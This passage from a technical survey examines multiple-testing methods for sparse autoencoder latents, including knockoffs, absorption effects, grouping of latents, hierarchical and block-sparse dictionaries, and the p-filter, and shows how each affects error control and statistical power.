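Suppose a latent is uncorrelated with all the others and has a marginal z of 10. If W compares ordinary least-squares coefficients, the difference between the latent's coefficient and its knockoff's has a z of 10 × √(s/2). With s = 1 this is 7.1, and the latent almost always beats its knockoff. With s = 0.02 it is 1.0, and the latent wins only 84% of the time, versus 50% for a null latent. Candès and colleagues warn that λ tends to be extremely small when there are many variables, which leaves equicorrelated knockoffs with very little power.

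Enkhbayar's version differs by adding a "ridge" of 0.002 to the variance of every latent and by not rescaling the latents to variance 1. The ridge keeps λ at 0.002 or more, so s is at least 0.004 even if the dictionary contains exact copies. Without the ridge, exact copies would make s zero and every knockoff identical to its latent. But this minimum barely separates latents with a large variance from their knockoffs. The correlation between a latent and its knockoff is roughly 1 − s/v, where v is the latent's variance. With s = 0.004, the correlation is 0.996 for a latent with variance 1 and 0.8 for one with variance 0.02. The ridge also makes the knockoffs match a slightly altered covariance matrix, which is another small departure from the swap condition.

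The paper does not report s, so the loss of power is unknown. The 129 selections suggest that the test kept some power, but invalid knockoffs can also produce selections.

Other constructions can limit the damage to the near-duplicates. One chooses a separate s for each latent to minimise the average correlation between latents and their knockoffs. The near-duplicates still get tiny values, but unrelated latents can keep s = 1. Spector and Janson (2020), in *Powerful Knockoffs via Minimizing Reconstructability*, found a different problem with this approach. If every pair of variables has the same correlation of at least 0.5, the sum of a variable and its knockoff is the same for every variable. A regression can use that sum to rebuild a real variable from the knockoffs, and may then assign its effect to the wrong variable. They proved that power falls to zero in this case for almost any choice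 of W.

They solve this by generating knockoffs that make each variable as hard as possible to reconstruct from the rest. In simulations with 500 correlated variables, of which 50 had real effects, this often gave much higher power. The method would help with the other latents in a dictionary, but a near-duplicate's conditional z would still be only 1.4. Group knockoffs avoid this problem by testing the two near-duplicates together.

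### Marginal tests count every fragment

Marginal tests keep their power when latents overlap, but the number of significant results is hard to interpret. In *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data*, Carlson (2025) used SAE latents to reanalyse economics experiments with open-ended questions. Carlson tested whether the share of answers on which each latent fired differed between the treatment and control groups.

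In one experiment, 879 participants explained why another person had joined a campaign against defunding the police. Some had seen a tweet indicating that the person first read an article supporting the campaign. Carlson tested 4,697 latents while holding the FWER at 0.05, and found five significant differences of 9 to 15 percentage points. These are the descriptions of the five latents:

- references to the Washington Post as a cited source
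- the word "article" referring to a cited source
- reading or encountering an article with information
- references to articles or editorials as persuasive sources
- verbs and phrases for what an article says or implies

All five concern the article. They count as five discoveries, although a reader would probably call them one.

Carlson then switched to a more lenient error rate, the k-FWER, which is the probability of at least k false discoveries. With k = 5, there were 15 discoveries. Since five or more are unlikely to be false, Carlson concludes that at least 11 are probably genuine. This conclusion is about individual latents, so it would still hold if the 11 genuine ones were all fragments of "cites an article" and the four that seemed to add something new were all false.

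Carlson acknowledges the redundancy. In another reanalysis, with 162 discoveries, the plots combine latents with similar descriptions. This grouping comes after the tests, so the error rate still applies to individual latents.

Fragments can also let in unrelated false findings, because the p-value threshold in the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure becomes more lenient as the number of findings grows. Suppose that one concept in a large dictionary is truly related to the outcome, all the other latents are independent nulls, and the target FDR is 0.05. If the concept has one latent, about one study in ten will also report a false latent. If the concept has 40 latents, all with very small p-values, a study will typically also report about two false latents. The false share is then about 5% when counted by latent, which meets the target, but two out of three when counted by concept.

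### Absorption under both tests

Absorption has a different effect, because it moves cases from one latent to another instead of repeating them. In the toy model described earlier, the parent feature occurs in 25% of inputs and the child in 5%, always together with the parent. Suppose that the outcome depends only on the parent feature, that latents are simply on or off, and that a perfect parent latent would have a marginal z of 10. The typical z-statistics are then as follows:

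| Latent and test | Without absorption | With absorption |
|---|---|---|
| Parent, marginal | 10 | 8.7 |
| Parent, conditional | 9.2 | 9.2 |
| Child, marginal | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Child, conditional | 0 | 5.0 |

The marginal test reports both latents in either dictionary, and a researcher couldn't tell from the small drop in the parent's z, from 10 to 8.7, that the parent misses a fifth of its cases. In the conditional test, the child's z rises from 0 to 5.0 because absorption makes its null hypothesis false. A researcher could easily misread this as evidence that the child feature has its own effect on the outcome.

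The conditional test tends to miss specific latents when many of them each absorb a few cases. A latent that absorbs 1% of the parent's cases has a conditional z of only about 1.15. Its null hypothesis is false, but the test will rarely reject it, so a study like Enkhbayar's will usually treat the latent as noise. A filter for high average activation may remove the latent before the test.

### Testing descriptions instead of latents

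In *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation*, Movva, Peng and colleagues (2025) use latents only to suggest hypotheses, which they then test as written descriptions. Their method, HypotheSAEs, trains an SAE on text embeddings and uses a lasso to select 20 latents that together predict an outcome. GPT-4o compares texts on which a latent fires strongly with texts on which it fires weakly and describes the difference. GPT-4o-mini then reads held-out texts and marks whether each description applies.

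The final test is a regression of the outcome on all 20 sets of marks. The new texts had no influence on which hypotheses the method proposed, so the correction needs to cover only the 20 tests, not the whole dictionary. The Bonferroni threshold is 0.05/20 = 0.0025, which holds the FWER at 0.05 within each dataset, not across all of them.

Movva and colleagues applied the method to news headlines and their click rates, Yelp reviews and their star ratings, and speeches in the US Congress and the speaker's party. In each case, 15 of the 20 hypotheses were significant, or 45 of 60 in total. The best of three competing methods produced 24 significant hypotheses. The count depends on how many hypotheses are requested. Asking for 100 about the speeches instead of 20 raised the number of significant ones from 15 to 33.

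This approach makes a finding less dependent on one dictionary. Another laboratory can test "mentions food poisoning" on its own reviews without training an SAE. The description may also correct for some absorption. If a latent is described as "words starting with S", a language model applying that description should also mark "short", even though the latent doesn't fire on it.

However, a description can be a poor match for its latent. Movva and colleagues measure a hypothesis by its separation, the difference in the average outcome between texts with and without the property. For outcomes between 0 and 1, they proved that

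|separation of description − separation of latent| ≤ (1 − m) / r

where m is the lower of the description's precision and recall as a predictor of the latent. The denominator r is the share of texts without the property or the share on which the latent is silent, whichever is smaller, and is close to 1 for rare properties. If m is 0.8, the description could lose about 0.2 of the latent's separation. The significant headline hypotheses have separations between 0.09 and 0.26, so a loss of that size could remove most of them.

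A test with known answers shows that latents can also have the wrong scope. Movva and colleagues labelled Wikipedia articles as positive if they belonged to any of five topics, then checked whether the method recovered those topics. The method recovered two exactly. For "roads in the northeastern United States" it produced "New York State routes", which is too narrow, and for "battles since 1800" it produced "historical battles", which is too broad.

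The regression tests each hypothesis given the other 19, so it has some of the advantages of a conditional test. In the speeches, discussion of economic growth barely differs by party, with a separation of 0.01, yet the hypothesis is significant once the others are in the model. *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026) goes further by accounting for background variables when selecting the latents.

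Testing the hypotheses together should also penalise redundancy, but much of it survives. At least six of the 15 significant Yelp hypotheses are about bad service or staff behaviour, including these three:

- criticizes the behavior or attitude of staff
- mentions rude or aggressive behavior from restaurant staff
- complains about rude or unprofessional behavior from staff or management

Two similar hypotheses may both be significant in a joint regression because they describe different things, such as a cold waiter and an abusive one. But errors in the language model's marks could have the same effect. If two descriptions mean the same thing and the model makes different mistakes with each, the two sets of marks together measure the concept better than either does alone, and with 10,000 held-out reviews even a small improvement is detectable. Significance therefore doesn't establish that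 the hypotheses are distinct. These tests also don't measure what would happen if someone intervened on a latent, a limitation that Guo and colleagues point out for error control in general.

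## Forming groups of latents before testing

A joint test can detect two near-duplicate latents that separate conditional tests miss because each makes the other redundant. To use joint tests on a whole dictionary, a researcher has to decide which latents to group together. The null hypothesis for each test, called the group null, is that no latent in the group carries signal. Rejecting it shows that at least one latent in the group is informative, but not which one. If the group mixes unrelated latents, the researcher may learn little about any concept from a rejection, even if it is statistically valid.

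### Clustering decoder directions

The least compute-intensive way to form groups uses only the decoder directions, so it needs no text. An informal post, *HDBSCAN is Surprisingly Effective at Finding Interpretable Clusters*, applies this to SAEs for GPT-2 and Gemma 2. It uses HDBSCAN, an algorithm that finds dense regions and labels everything outside them as noise. One cluster at layer 0 of GPT-2 contains 17 latents for compass directions: four for north, four for south, three for east, five for west and one for northeast. Testing these latents separately could produce 17 findings, while testing them as a group produces at most one.

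HDBSCAN labelled more than 90% of latents as noise at every layer of Gemma. It did best on one GPT-2 layer, where about 35% of latents joined a cluster. Researchers must therefore either drop the noise latents, and with them most of the dictionary, or still test mostly single latents.

Looser rules group more latents but can join ones that have little in common. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) describes linking any two latents of a Mistral-7B SAE whose cosine similarity is at least 0.5, then treating each connected set as a cluster. This rule can put two latents that are 120 degrees apart in the same cluster because each is 60 degrees from a third.

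The same paper measures redundancy in clusters of more than three latents by counting how many dimensions are needed to capture 80% of the variation among their decoder directions. The median cluster had 1.67 times as many latents as dimensions in Mistral, and 2.18 times as many in GPT-2, where the clusters came from a different algorithm. These ratios somewhat overstate the redundancy because the 80% cutoff leaves out some dimensions. Even mutually perpendicular directions would have a ratio of about 1.25.

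Other algorithms put every latent in a cluster. In *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, Levinson (2026) divided the 16,384 latents of an SAE for Gemma 2 9B into 512 clusters, and then again into 768. Levinson was looking for clusters whose combined activity forms a triangle or similar shape, with corners that stand for alternatives such as first, second and third person. Thirteen clusters passed the screening.

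Levinson also put random groups of the same sizes through the same screening, and three of them passed. If that is a fair estimate of what chance produces, about a quarter of the 13 could be spurious. The control is worth copying because this kind of algorithm returns clusters whether or not the latents have any real structure. Both runs divided up the same latents, so one real structure could also appear twice among the 13.

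### Grouping latents that fire together

Latents that cover different parts of a curve may point in quite different directions, so Bhalla and colleagues warn that similar directions are not enough to find such groups. The alternative is to look at when latents fire. Clarke, Bhatnagar and Bloom (2024), in *Compositionality and Ambiguity*, scored each pair of latents by its Jaccard similarity:

J = tokens on which both fire / tokens on which at least one fires

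They treated the latents as a network and removed the weakest links until the largest connected group had at most 200 members. Many latents ended up alone, and the rest formed small groups.

Some of these groups reveal patterns that their members don't reveal individually. A group of eight latents at layer 0 of GPT-2 has one latent for each day of the week, plus an eighth. Comparing the eighth with the others shows that it marks any day name that has no space before it. A researcher who looked only at its top examples would mistake it for a second "Tuesday" latent.

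The limit of 200 is arbitrary, and it makes every group depend on the largest one. In Gemma 2, so many latents fire together on the special token that starts a text that the cutoff became too high, and Clarke and colleagues had to exclude special tokens. They also found that groups become smaller and rarer as width increases, so a group from one dictionary may have no counterpart in a wider one.

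Two latents can also fire together only because their concepts tend to appear in the same texts. Jerpelea and Ananthram (2026), in *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers*, tested how much this harms grouping on artificial data with 128 known features, half of them straight lines and half curved. They trained an SAE, grouped its latents by two methods based on firing statistics, and measured how much of each feature's variance the best group recovered. The averages for the two methods were 0.60 and 0.65 when features occurred independently, but fell to 0.41 and 0.59 when features tended to occur together.

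### Absorbed pairs never fire together

Absorption causes the opposite error, because it separates latents that belong together. In the toy model, with the parent in 25% of inputs and the child in 5%, the two latents compare as follows:

| Parent and child latents | Without absorption | With full absorption |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs on which both fire | 5% | 0% |
| Jaccard similarity | 0.20 | 0 |
| Cosine similarity of decoder directions | 0 | 0.71 |

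Co-occurrence can link this pair only in the dictionary without absorption, and decoder similarity can link it only in the dictionary with absorption. A researcher could combine the two criteria, but the overlap in real dictionaries is usually much smaller than 0.71. For "short", it was 0.12.

Clarke and colleagues found a probable case at layer 0 of Gemma 2. One of their groups responds to the number words from "two" to "ten" but not to "one". They trained a linear probe to detect all ten words and looked for latents that point in a similar direction to the probe. The closest match was a latent that fires most on "one", but it rarely fires with the other number latents, so it isn't in the group. They suggest absorption as an explanation but did not test it.

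If the two latents in an absorbed pair end up in different groups, both groups can be significant, just as both latents pass marginal tests in the toy model. Both rejections are correct, but the study counts one concept twice.

Bhalla and colleagues propose that a tendency not to fire together should also count as evidence that latents belong in a group. They fit an Ising model to the record of which latents are on or off. The model gives each pair a coupling, which is positive if the two tend to fire together and negative if one tends to be off when the other is on. Latents that tile a curve have negative couplings, and absorbed pairs should too. In artificial data, groups based on the couplings matched the true manifolds.

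When a latent is rare, it is hard to detect that it avoids firing with another. Suppose a parent latent fires on 5% of tokens and an absorbing latent fires on 10 tokens in a million. If they were unrelated, they would fire together on an average of 0.5 tokens per million, so a count of zero is no evidence of a link. Jerpelea and Ananthram tried couplings and correlations on SAEs for real vision models and had little success.

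### Dictionaries that learn a tree

Some dictionaries learn the groups during training. *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (Muchane, Richardson and colleagues, 2025) uses a mixture-of-experts design, in which only a few parts of a network run on each input. A top-level SAE has general latents such as "dog", each with its own small SAE for more specific cases such as "corgi". The small SAE runs only if its parent latent is active, and it contributes at most one child latent. The output for a corgi is the "dog" direction plus a correction for the breed.

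A child in this design cannot fire without its parent, so it cannot absorb the parent's cases, although another top-level latent still could. On activations from Gemma 2 2B, Muchane and colleagues found less absorption and fewer duplicates across languages than in a standard SAE. Of the eight most active latents for an English sentence and the eight for its French translation, an average of 8.4 of the 16 were not shared, versus 9.8 for the standard SAE. The design's weakness is that every parent gets the same number of children, 16 or 64, however many kinds the concept has.

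Luo, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *From Atoms to Trees*, let the number of children vary. They trained four SAEs together, with widths from 2,048 to 16,384, and assigned each latent to the most similar latent in the next smaller dictionary. An extra term in the loss pulls each parent towards its children:

‖parent's contribution − sum of its children's contributions‖²

They updated the assignments every 5,000 training steps and assigned no parent to the 20% of latents with the weakest matches. At the largest width, the absorption score was 0.078, compared with 0.156 for an ordinary SAE.

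The tree is only approximate. At layer 13 of Gemma 2 2B, parents were active 77% of the time when their children fired, compared with 66% in the tree Luo and colleagues built from separately trained SAEs. On Qwen3-4B, the figures were 35% and 31%, so children mostly fired without their parents. Each latent also has only one parent, so "tennis racket" could belong under tennis or under rackets but not both. And because training makes each parent resemble the sum of its children, parents and children would hide each other's effects in a conditional test that includes several levels at once.

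### What a concept hierarchy must satisfy

Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, set out seven requirements for a tree or network of concepts:

| Requirement | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Interpretability | Each latent corresponds to a concept that people understand |
| Abstractness | A child is more specific than its parent |
| Sibling similarity | Children of the same parent are related |
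| Implication | If a child is active, so is its parent |
| Dominance | The parent is usually at least as active as the child |
| Refinement | An active parent often has at least one active child |
| Correlation | The parent's activation rises with its children's |

They turned each requirement into a score that needs no labels. For abstractness, for example, they counted a latent as more specific if the images that activate it are more alike. They tested this score on the known hierarchy of ImageNet, a large labelled image collection, and it ordered 94% of parent-child pairs correctly.

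They then trained six kinds of SAE, each with about 6,144 latents, on image representations from three models. For five of the six, they had to construct the hierarchy afterwards by linking two latents if one was active on at least 90% of the other's firings, weighted by strength. The sixth, a type of Matryoshka SAE that nests the number of active latents instead of the dictionary sizes, did not need this step. With an ordinary TopK SAE on CLIP, a model trained on images and captions, the method linked about a third of the latents. It grouped related concepts together, but most of the hierarchies had only two levels.

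Most of the failures concern how strongly latents fire. Even when parent and child are both active, the parent often fires more weakly when the child fires more strongly, which Grandien and colleagues call soft absorption. It occurred in a substantial number of groups in every design. Ordinary, or hard, absorption is less visible in these results because of how they built the hierarchies. If a child absorbs its parent's cases, the parent is active on fewer than 90% of the child's firings, so the rule does not link the pair.

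Muchane and colleagues' design did badly on these images. Children fired together with their parents, as the design requires, but the images for a typical child were about as varied as random ones. By the abstractness score, parents were usually more specific than their children. Muchane and colleagues had supported their hierarchy mainly with examples from text, such as a marriage latent with children for divorce and engagement. The design may work better on text, but nobody has computed the same scores for it on text.

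A coherent group can also reflect how the model was trained. One group in CLIP contains latents for swimming pools, fishing ponds and billiard tables, presumably because captions use the word "pool" for several of them. If this group predicts some outcome, a researcher still has to find out whether water or billiards is responsible.

### Dictionaries made of blocks

A tree still consists of single directions. Block-sparse featurizers, which Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, introduced mainly for vision models, make a small group of directions the basic component. If D₁ is the list of directions in block 1 and z₁ the list of their activations, the output is

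x̂ = z₁D₁ + z₂D₂ + z₃D₃ + …

The strength of a block is the length of its activation vector, ‖z‖. Two of the three variants keep the k strongest blocks and set the rest to zero, while the third shrinks all blocks and removes the weak ones. Activations within an active block can take any value, including negative ones. The sparsity rule therefore limits how many concepts are active but not how many directions each one uses, which removes the incentive to tile a curve with many latents.

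In the variant with perpendicular directions, a researcher can rotate the directions within a block and adjust the activations to match without changing the block's strength or output. A single direction in such a block has no meaning of its own, so the block is the smallest unit that makes sense to test.

On artificial data built from known lines and curved surfaces, the matching block recovered 93–97% of a feature's variance, compared with about 53% for a TopK SAE. In the vision model DINOv3, typical concepts had two to four dimensions. Fel and colleagues also re-examined a well-known set of curve-detecting neurons in an older vision model, InceptionV1. Each responds to a different orientation, but they found that all of them read from one continuous feature.

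Features can still split across blocks. Jerpelea and Ananthram trained block-sparse featurizers on their 128 artificial features, with up to three dimensions per feature and per block. Average recovery was 0.77 whether or not features tended to occur together, which is better than either way of grouping SAE latents. But some features needed more than one block, almost always two. This happened with 128, 256 and 512 blocks. Allowing more active blocks made splitting worse, and with eight active instead of four, every feature split.

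Neither kind of clustering would easily repair these splits. The two blocks were nearly perpendicular, so you can't tell from their directions that they are connected. They fired together more often than chance would predict, but still not very often. Which features split also varied from seed to seed, and every feature fit into one block in at least one of ten runs.

Jerpelea and Ananthram reduced the problem with a rule called Tournament Top-K, which stops overlapping blocks from being active on the same input and eventually gives the feature to the block that wins more often. This raised the share of well-recovered curved features from 77% to 90%. The opposite error also occurred, with up to three unrelated straight-line features sharing one block. They tried mixing blocks of different sizes, but training did not match the sizes to the features. On real vision models, they report that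 most features were spread over several blocks, so they had to ablate quite a few blocks at once to see an effect.

### Keeping later tests valid

Later tests can be valid even if the grouping method produces poor groups, but they become invalid if the groups depend on the outcome in the same data. Suppose none of 1,000 independent latents is related to the outcome, and a researcher groups the ten most strongly correlated with it. Each of the ten will typically have a z-statistic above about 2.6 in absolute value. The sum of their squares will be at least 66, which would have a p-value below one in a billion for ten latents chosen in advance. On new data, the same group would be significant at the 0.05 level only 5% of the time.

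Grouping latents by decoder directions or by activations avoids this problem, even if the activations come from the texts used in the test. A simple test shuffles the labels among the texts many times and compares the real result with the shuffled ones. The comparison is fair because the groups were formed without the labels, so shuffling the labels doesn't change them.

Labels can influence the groups in less obvious ways. Chanin and colleagues detected splits with k-sparse probes, adding latents for as long as doing so improved a classifier, so the resulting groups depend on the labels. A researcher who looks at which latents correlate with the outcome and then adjusts the clusters to make them more coherent has also used the labels. Groups formed in either way need a test on separate data.

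The data can be divided as Grandien and colleagues did for CLIP and DINOv2. They used 500,000 images to build the hierarchies, another 500,000 to evaluate them, and the rest to train the SAEs. With text, each document should go entirely into one part. Splitting reduces statistical power, which is a problem when labels are scarce. Testing on half the data divides a typical z-statistic by √2, so a z of 3 becomes about 2.1.

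The choice of dictionary needs the same care. The GPT-2 SAEs that Clarke and colleagues used come in seven widths, from 768 to 49,152 latents. Suppose a researcher tests all seven, holds the FWER at 0.05 within each, and reports whichever gives a significant result. If nothing were related to the outcome and the seven analyses were independent, the chance of at least one false finding would be 1 − 0.95⁷, or about 30%. The analyses use the same texts, so they aren't independent and the real figure is probably lower, but it can still be well above 5%.

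The simplest solution is to fix the width and L0 before looking at the outcome labels. Reconstruction error and absorption on first letters can guide the choice, because neither involves the outcome. A researcher who wants the width that best suits the task, as Leask and colleagues recommend, can choose it on one part of the data and test on another. The third option is to test every width and correct for all of them. With seven widths, a Bonferroni correction holds the FWER at about 0.007 in each.

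The same applies to the settings of the grouping method, such as a similarity cutoff of 0.5, a maximum group size of 200 or a choice between 512 and 768 clusters. Each setting that a researcher tries against the labels counts as another analysis, even if it produces no finding.

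## Testing groups fixed in advance

Once researchers have divided a dictionary into groups without looking at the outcome, they can test the group null for each group, which is the hypothesis that no member carries signal. Rejecting it shows only that at least one member does. For example, if they reject the group null for the 17 compass latents from GPT-2, "north" may be the only one of the 17 that carries signal.

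With conditional nulls, this definition fails for exact copies, because they make each other's nulls true even if the pair is strongly related to the outcome. Katsevich and Sabatti (2017), in *Multilayer Knockoff Filter*, define the group null as the claim that the group as a whole adds no information about the outcome, given all the latents outside it. They prove that the two definitions agree if every combination of the variables' possible values can occur. Exact copies violate this condition, because one copy is never active without the other.

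The direct definition is therefore safer for SAEs, but it helps only if the copies are in the same group. If every member of a group has a copy in some other group, the group null is true no matter how informative its members are.

### Combining p-values

The simplest group test combines the members' p-values. *The p-filter* (Barber and Ramdas, 2015) uses the Simes p-value. For a group of n latents, this is the smallest of the n values obtained by multiplying the k-th smallest p-value by n/k. The test is exact for independent p-values and conservative for positively dependent ones.

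Suppose one latent in a group of five has a p-value of 0.01 and the others are all above 0.3. The group's Simes p-value is 5 × 0.01 = 0.05. If the other four are instead copies of the first, all five p-values are 0.01 and the Simes p-value is also 0.01, the same as for the first latent alone.

Other ways of combining p-values handle copies badly. Fisher's method, for example, adds the logarithms of the p-values as if each were new evidence, so five copies with a p-value of 0.10 each would get a combined p-value of 0.011. *A unified treatment of multiple testing with prior knowledge using the p-filter* (Ramdas, Barber and colleagues, 2017) lists Fisher's method as an option only when the p-values are independent, and p-values from latents for the same concept rarely are.

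### Group knockoffs

Ordinary knockoffs must be interchangeable with their latents one at a time, so a single pair of near-duplicate latents can weaken every test in a study. Dai and Barber (2016), in *The knockoff filter for FDR control in group-sparse and multitask regression*, use knockoffs that only need to be interchangeable with the latents one whole group at a time.

Let Σ be the correlation matrix of the latents. The correlations between latents and knockoffs are then

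Σ − S

In the ordinary construction, S can be nonzero only on the diagonal. In the group construction, it can also be nonzero for pairs of latents in the same group. Dai and Barber set the block of S for each group to γ times the same block of Σ, where

γ = 2λ or 1, whichever is smaller

Here λ is the smallest eigenvalue of the correlation matrix after a rescaling that removes all correlation within groups. Only correlation between groups can make λ small.

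If two latents have a correlation of 0.99 and all other pairs in the dictionary are uncorrelated, ordinary equicorrelated knockoffs give every latent a correlation of at least 0.98 with its knockoff. If the two latents form a group, γ is 1 and every latent has zero correlation with its knockoff. If they are in different groups, γ is at most 0.02 for every group, and the correlations are again at least 0.98. Exact copies need to be removed beforehand because the construction inverts Σ.

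The remaining steps resemble those of the ordinary knockoff method. A group lasso, which adds whole groups to a regression or leaves them out, selects from the real groups and their knockoffs. A group gets a positive score if it enters the model before its knockoff. The knockoff+ threshold keeps the group FDR, the expected share of reported groups that are false, at or below q. Dai and Barber proved this for linear regression with normal noise and at least as many observations as variables. Katsevich and Sabatti describe a version that doesn't assume a linear model, but it requires knowing the joint distribution of the latents, so knockoffs drawn from a normal distribution would still be a poor match for sparse activations.

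Dai and Barber simulated 3,000 observations of 1,000 variables in 200 groups of five, with real effects in 20 groups and a target FDR of 0.2. As they raised the correlation within groups from 0 to 0.9, keeping the groups uncorrelated, ordinary knockoffs lost power rapidly, while group knockoffs lost little. Both methods kept the group FDR below the target.

Grouping makes it harder to reach the minimum of ten findings that knockoff+ requires at q = 0.1, because twelve informative latents may form only five groups.

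### Groups with many weak members

Guo, Renaux and colleagues (2020), in *Group Inference in High Dimensions with Applications to Hierarchical Testing*, test a group without knockoffs by estimating how much of the outcome's variance it explains. In a linear regression, let β be the list of coefficients for the group's members and Σ their covariance matrix. The explained variance is

Q = βᵀΣβ

The group null is that Q is zero. The test estimates the coefficients with a lasso, corrects the resulting bias in the estimate of Q, and rejects the null if the corrected estimate is large compared with its standard error. It doesn't need to divide an effect among correlated members, because Q depends only on their joint contribution.

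In one simulation, 21 of the group's 171 members had small effects. With 500 observations and coefficients of 0.04, this test rejected the group null in 93% of runs. Two tests based on the largest single coefficient in the group rejected it in 11% and 13%. With no effects, this test rejected in under 1% of runs, so its power did not come from a lenient threshold.

In another simulation, five variables had pairwise correlations of 0.8, and two of them had real effects. With 250 observations and coefficients of 0.2, the largest-coefficient tests did better, with rejection rates of 94% and nearly 100%, compared with 67%. But the methods behind those tests were unreliable for individual variables. For a variable with no effect, one method's 95% confidence intervals contained the true value of zero in only 22–30% of runs, so a researcher using them would usually have wrongly concluded that the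 variable had an effect. When there were real effects, the intervals for Q contained the true value in 90–100% of runs.

The theory behind the test assumes that few coefficients are nonzero, at most a constant times √n / log p for n observations and p variables. Enkhbayar's sentiment study has 4,096 sentences and 32,768 latents, so √n / log p is about 6. The constant is unknown, so 6 isn't a strict limit, but splitting makes the assumption less plausible because it turns one nonzero coefficient into several.

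### Error rates do not carry over between levels

Suppose a study reports 100 latents. Ninety are true findings that belong to five concepts, and ten are false findings that each belong to a different, unrelated concept:

| Counted by | Findings | False findings | False share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent | 100 | 10 | 10% |
| Concept | 15 | 10 | 67% |

Katsevich and Sabatti give an approximate rule for cases like this, in which the true findings are concentrated in a few groups and the false ones are scattered:

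false share by group ≈ false share by variable × (variables reported / groups reported)

In the example, this is 10% × 100/15, or 67%. They also show the effect in a simulation with 500 variables in 50 groups, where 70 variables in ten groups had real effects. With ordinary knockoffs and a target of 20%, the false share was 21% among selected variables and 58% among selected groups. The inflation may be smaller with SAE latents, because near-duplicates share chance correlations with the outcome and so tend to produce false findings together.

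Controlling false discoveries among groups doesn't control them among individual latents either. Suppose a study correctly reports five groups of 20 latents, and each group has only one informative latent. A reader who takes the findings to apply to all 100 latents will be wrong about 95 of them.

The same thing happens when researchers pool results across outcomes. Dai and Barber simulated five related outcomes, ran ordinary knockoffs on each, and reported every variable selected for at least one. The pooled list's FDR exceeded the target. They suggest this happened because the true findings overlapped between outcomes while the false ones differed. Searching one dictionary for latents related to any of several kinds of harmful text would have the same problem.

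### The p-filter

To report both latents and groups, a researcher could run Benjamini-Hochberg on the latents and again on the groups' Simes p-values. Barber and Ramdas show that the two lists can conflict, because a group can be significant when none of its members are, and a latent can be significant when its group isn't. Keeping only the findings on which both lists agree removes the conflict, but the false discovery rate is then no longer guaranteed to stay within its target. If this removed 60 of the 90 true latents in the example above and none of the false ones, the false share would rise from 10% to 25%.

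Their p-filter controls the FDR at all levels together. At the level of single latents, each latent counts as a group of one. The procedure has four steps:

1. Give each level a threshold, starting at its target FDR.
2. Select every latent whose group has a Simes p-value at or below the threshold at every level. Count a group as found if it contains a selected latent.
3. For each level in turn, estimate the false share with the formula below, and lower the threshold until the estimate is no greater than the target.
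4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until no threshold changes.

(number of groups at the level × threshold) / number of groups found at the level

Here is a small example with twelve latents and a target of 0.1 at both levels:

| Group | p-values of its latents | Simes p-value |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.0001, 0.0004, 0.002 | 0.0003 |
| B | 0.03, 0.5, 0.8 | 0.09 |
| C | 0.2, 0.4, 0.7 | 0.6 |
| D | 0.3, 0.6, 0.9 | 0.9 |

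Benjamini-Hochberg on the latents alone selects four, the three in group A and the first in group B. The p-filter also starts with these four, and its latent threshold falls to 0.033. But reporting two groups out of four requires a group threshold of 0.05 or less, and group B's p-value is 0.09. The group threshold therefore falls to 0.025, which removes group B. With only three latents left, the latent threshold also falls to 0.025. All three latents in group A still pass, and the procedure stops.

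Barber and Ramdas proved that the FDR is at or below its target at every level if the p-values are independent or positively dependent. The levels don't have to be nested, so a researcher who pools dictionaries from several layers of a model could group the latents both by concept and by layer.

How much power the p-filter loses depends on how the signals are arranged. In a simulation with 1,000 hypotheses in 100 groups, where 55 real signals were spread over ten groups, the p-filter had only slightly less power than Benjamini-Hochberg, which failed to control the group FDR. In another simulation, the signals formed two blocks in a grid, plus 15 isolated signals that were each alone in their row and column. Benjamini-Hochberg was much better at finding the isolated ones. A concept with one clean latent is like one of these isolated signals if the other latents in its group are unrelated to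 the concept. In a group of ten, the clean latent's p-value must typically be ten times smaller to give the same Simes p-value as it would alone.

### The multilayer knockoff filter

Katsevich and Sabatti combine the p-filter with knockoffs. They build separate group knockoffs for each level and give every group a score W, which tends to be large if the group predicts the outcome better than its knockoff. A latent is a finding if its group's W reaches the threshold at every level. They estimate the number of false findings by counting the groups whose scores are at least as far below zero as the threshold is above it, and they use the lowest thresholds that keep the estimated share of false findings within the target at every level.

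They proved that the FDR at each level is at most 1.93 times its target when the estimate includes the extra 1 of the knockoff+ rule. The factor allows for the worst possible dependence between levels, and a researcher can offset it by dividing the targets by 1.93. They simulated 2,000 variables in 200 groups, with 75 real effects spread over 10, 20 or 40 groups, and the FDR stayed within the target without this correction. In most cases the method lost little or no power compared with ordinary knockoffs, even when the effects were thinly spread.

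They also looked for genetic variants that influence HDL cholesterol in 5,335 people:

| Method | Variants found | Genes found | Genes with support in the literature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary knockoffs | 23 | 11 | 6 |
| Multilayer knockoff filter | 13 | 6 | 5 |

Controlling errors by gene removed four of the five genes that had no support in the literature. It also removed one supported gene. An unsupported gene could still be a new discovery, so the reduction in false findings is an estimate.

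This example is less encouraging for SAEs than it looks, because Katsevich and Sabatti first removed variants until no two had a correlation above 0.3. Near-duplicate latents would cause trouble at the level of single latents, because the filter reports a group only if one of its members passes at every level, and near-duplicates rarely pass a conditional test on their own. A group with an excellent score could therefore be missing from the results. One solution is to use only levels made of groups. Katsevich and Sabatti also mention a modified filter that can report a group without reporting any of its members. The p-filter with marginal p-values avoids the problem, since near-duplicates pass marginal tests together.

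### Dependence between latents

The p-filter's guarantee requires positive dependence, which SAE latents don't always have. For one-sided p-values from normal test statistics, Ramdas and colleagues explain that the condition holds for every latent only if no two statistics are negatively correlated. Absorption makes parent and child latents negatively correlated (−0.11 in the toy model).

Violating the condition may do little harm in practice. Katsevich and Sabatti used two-sided p-values that also violated it, and the p-filter still controlled the FDR at both levels in their simulations. Ramdas and colleagues offer a version of the p-filter that is valid under any dependence but much stricter. With 512 groups, the standard correction divides the group threshold by about 6.8.

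### Groups that do not match concepts

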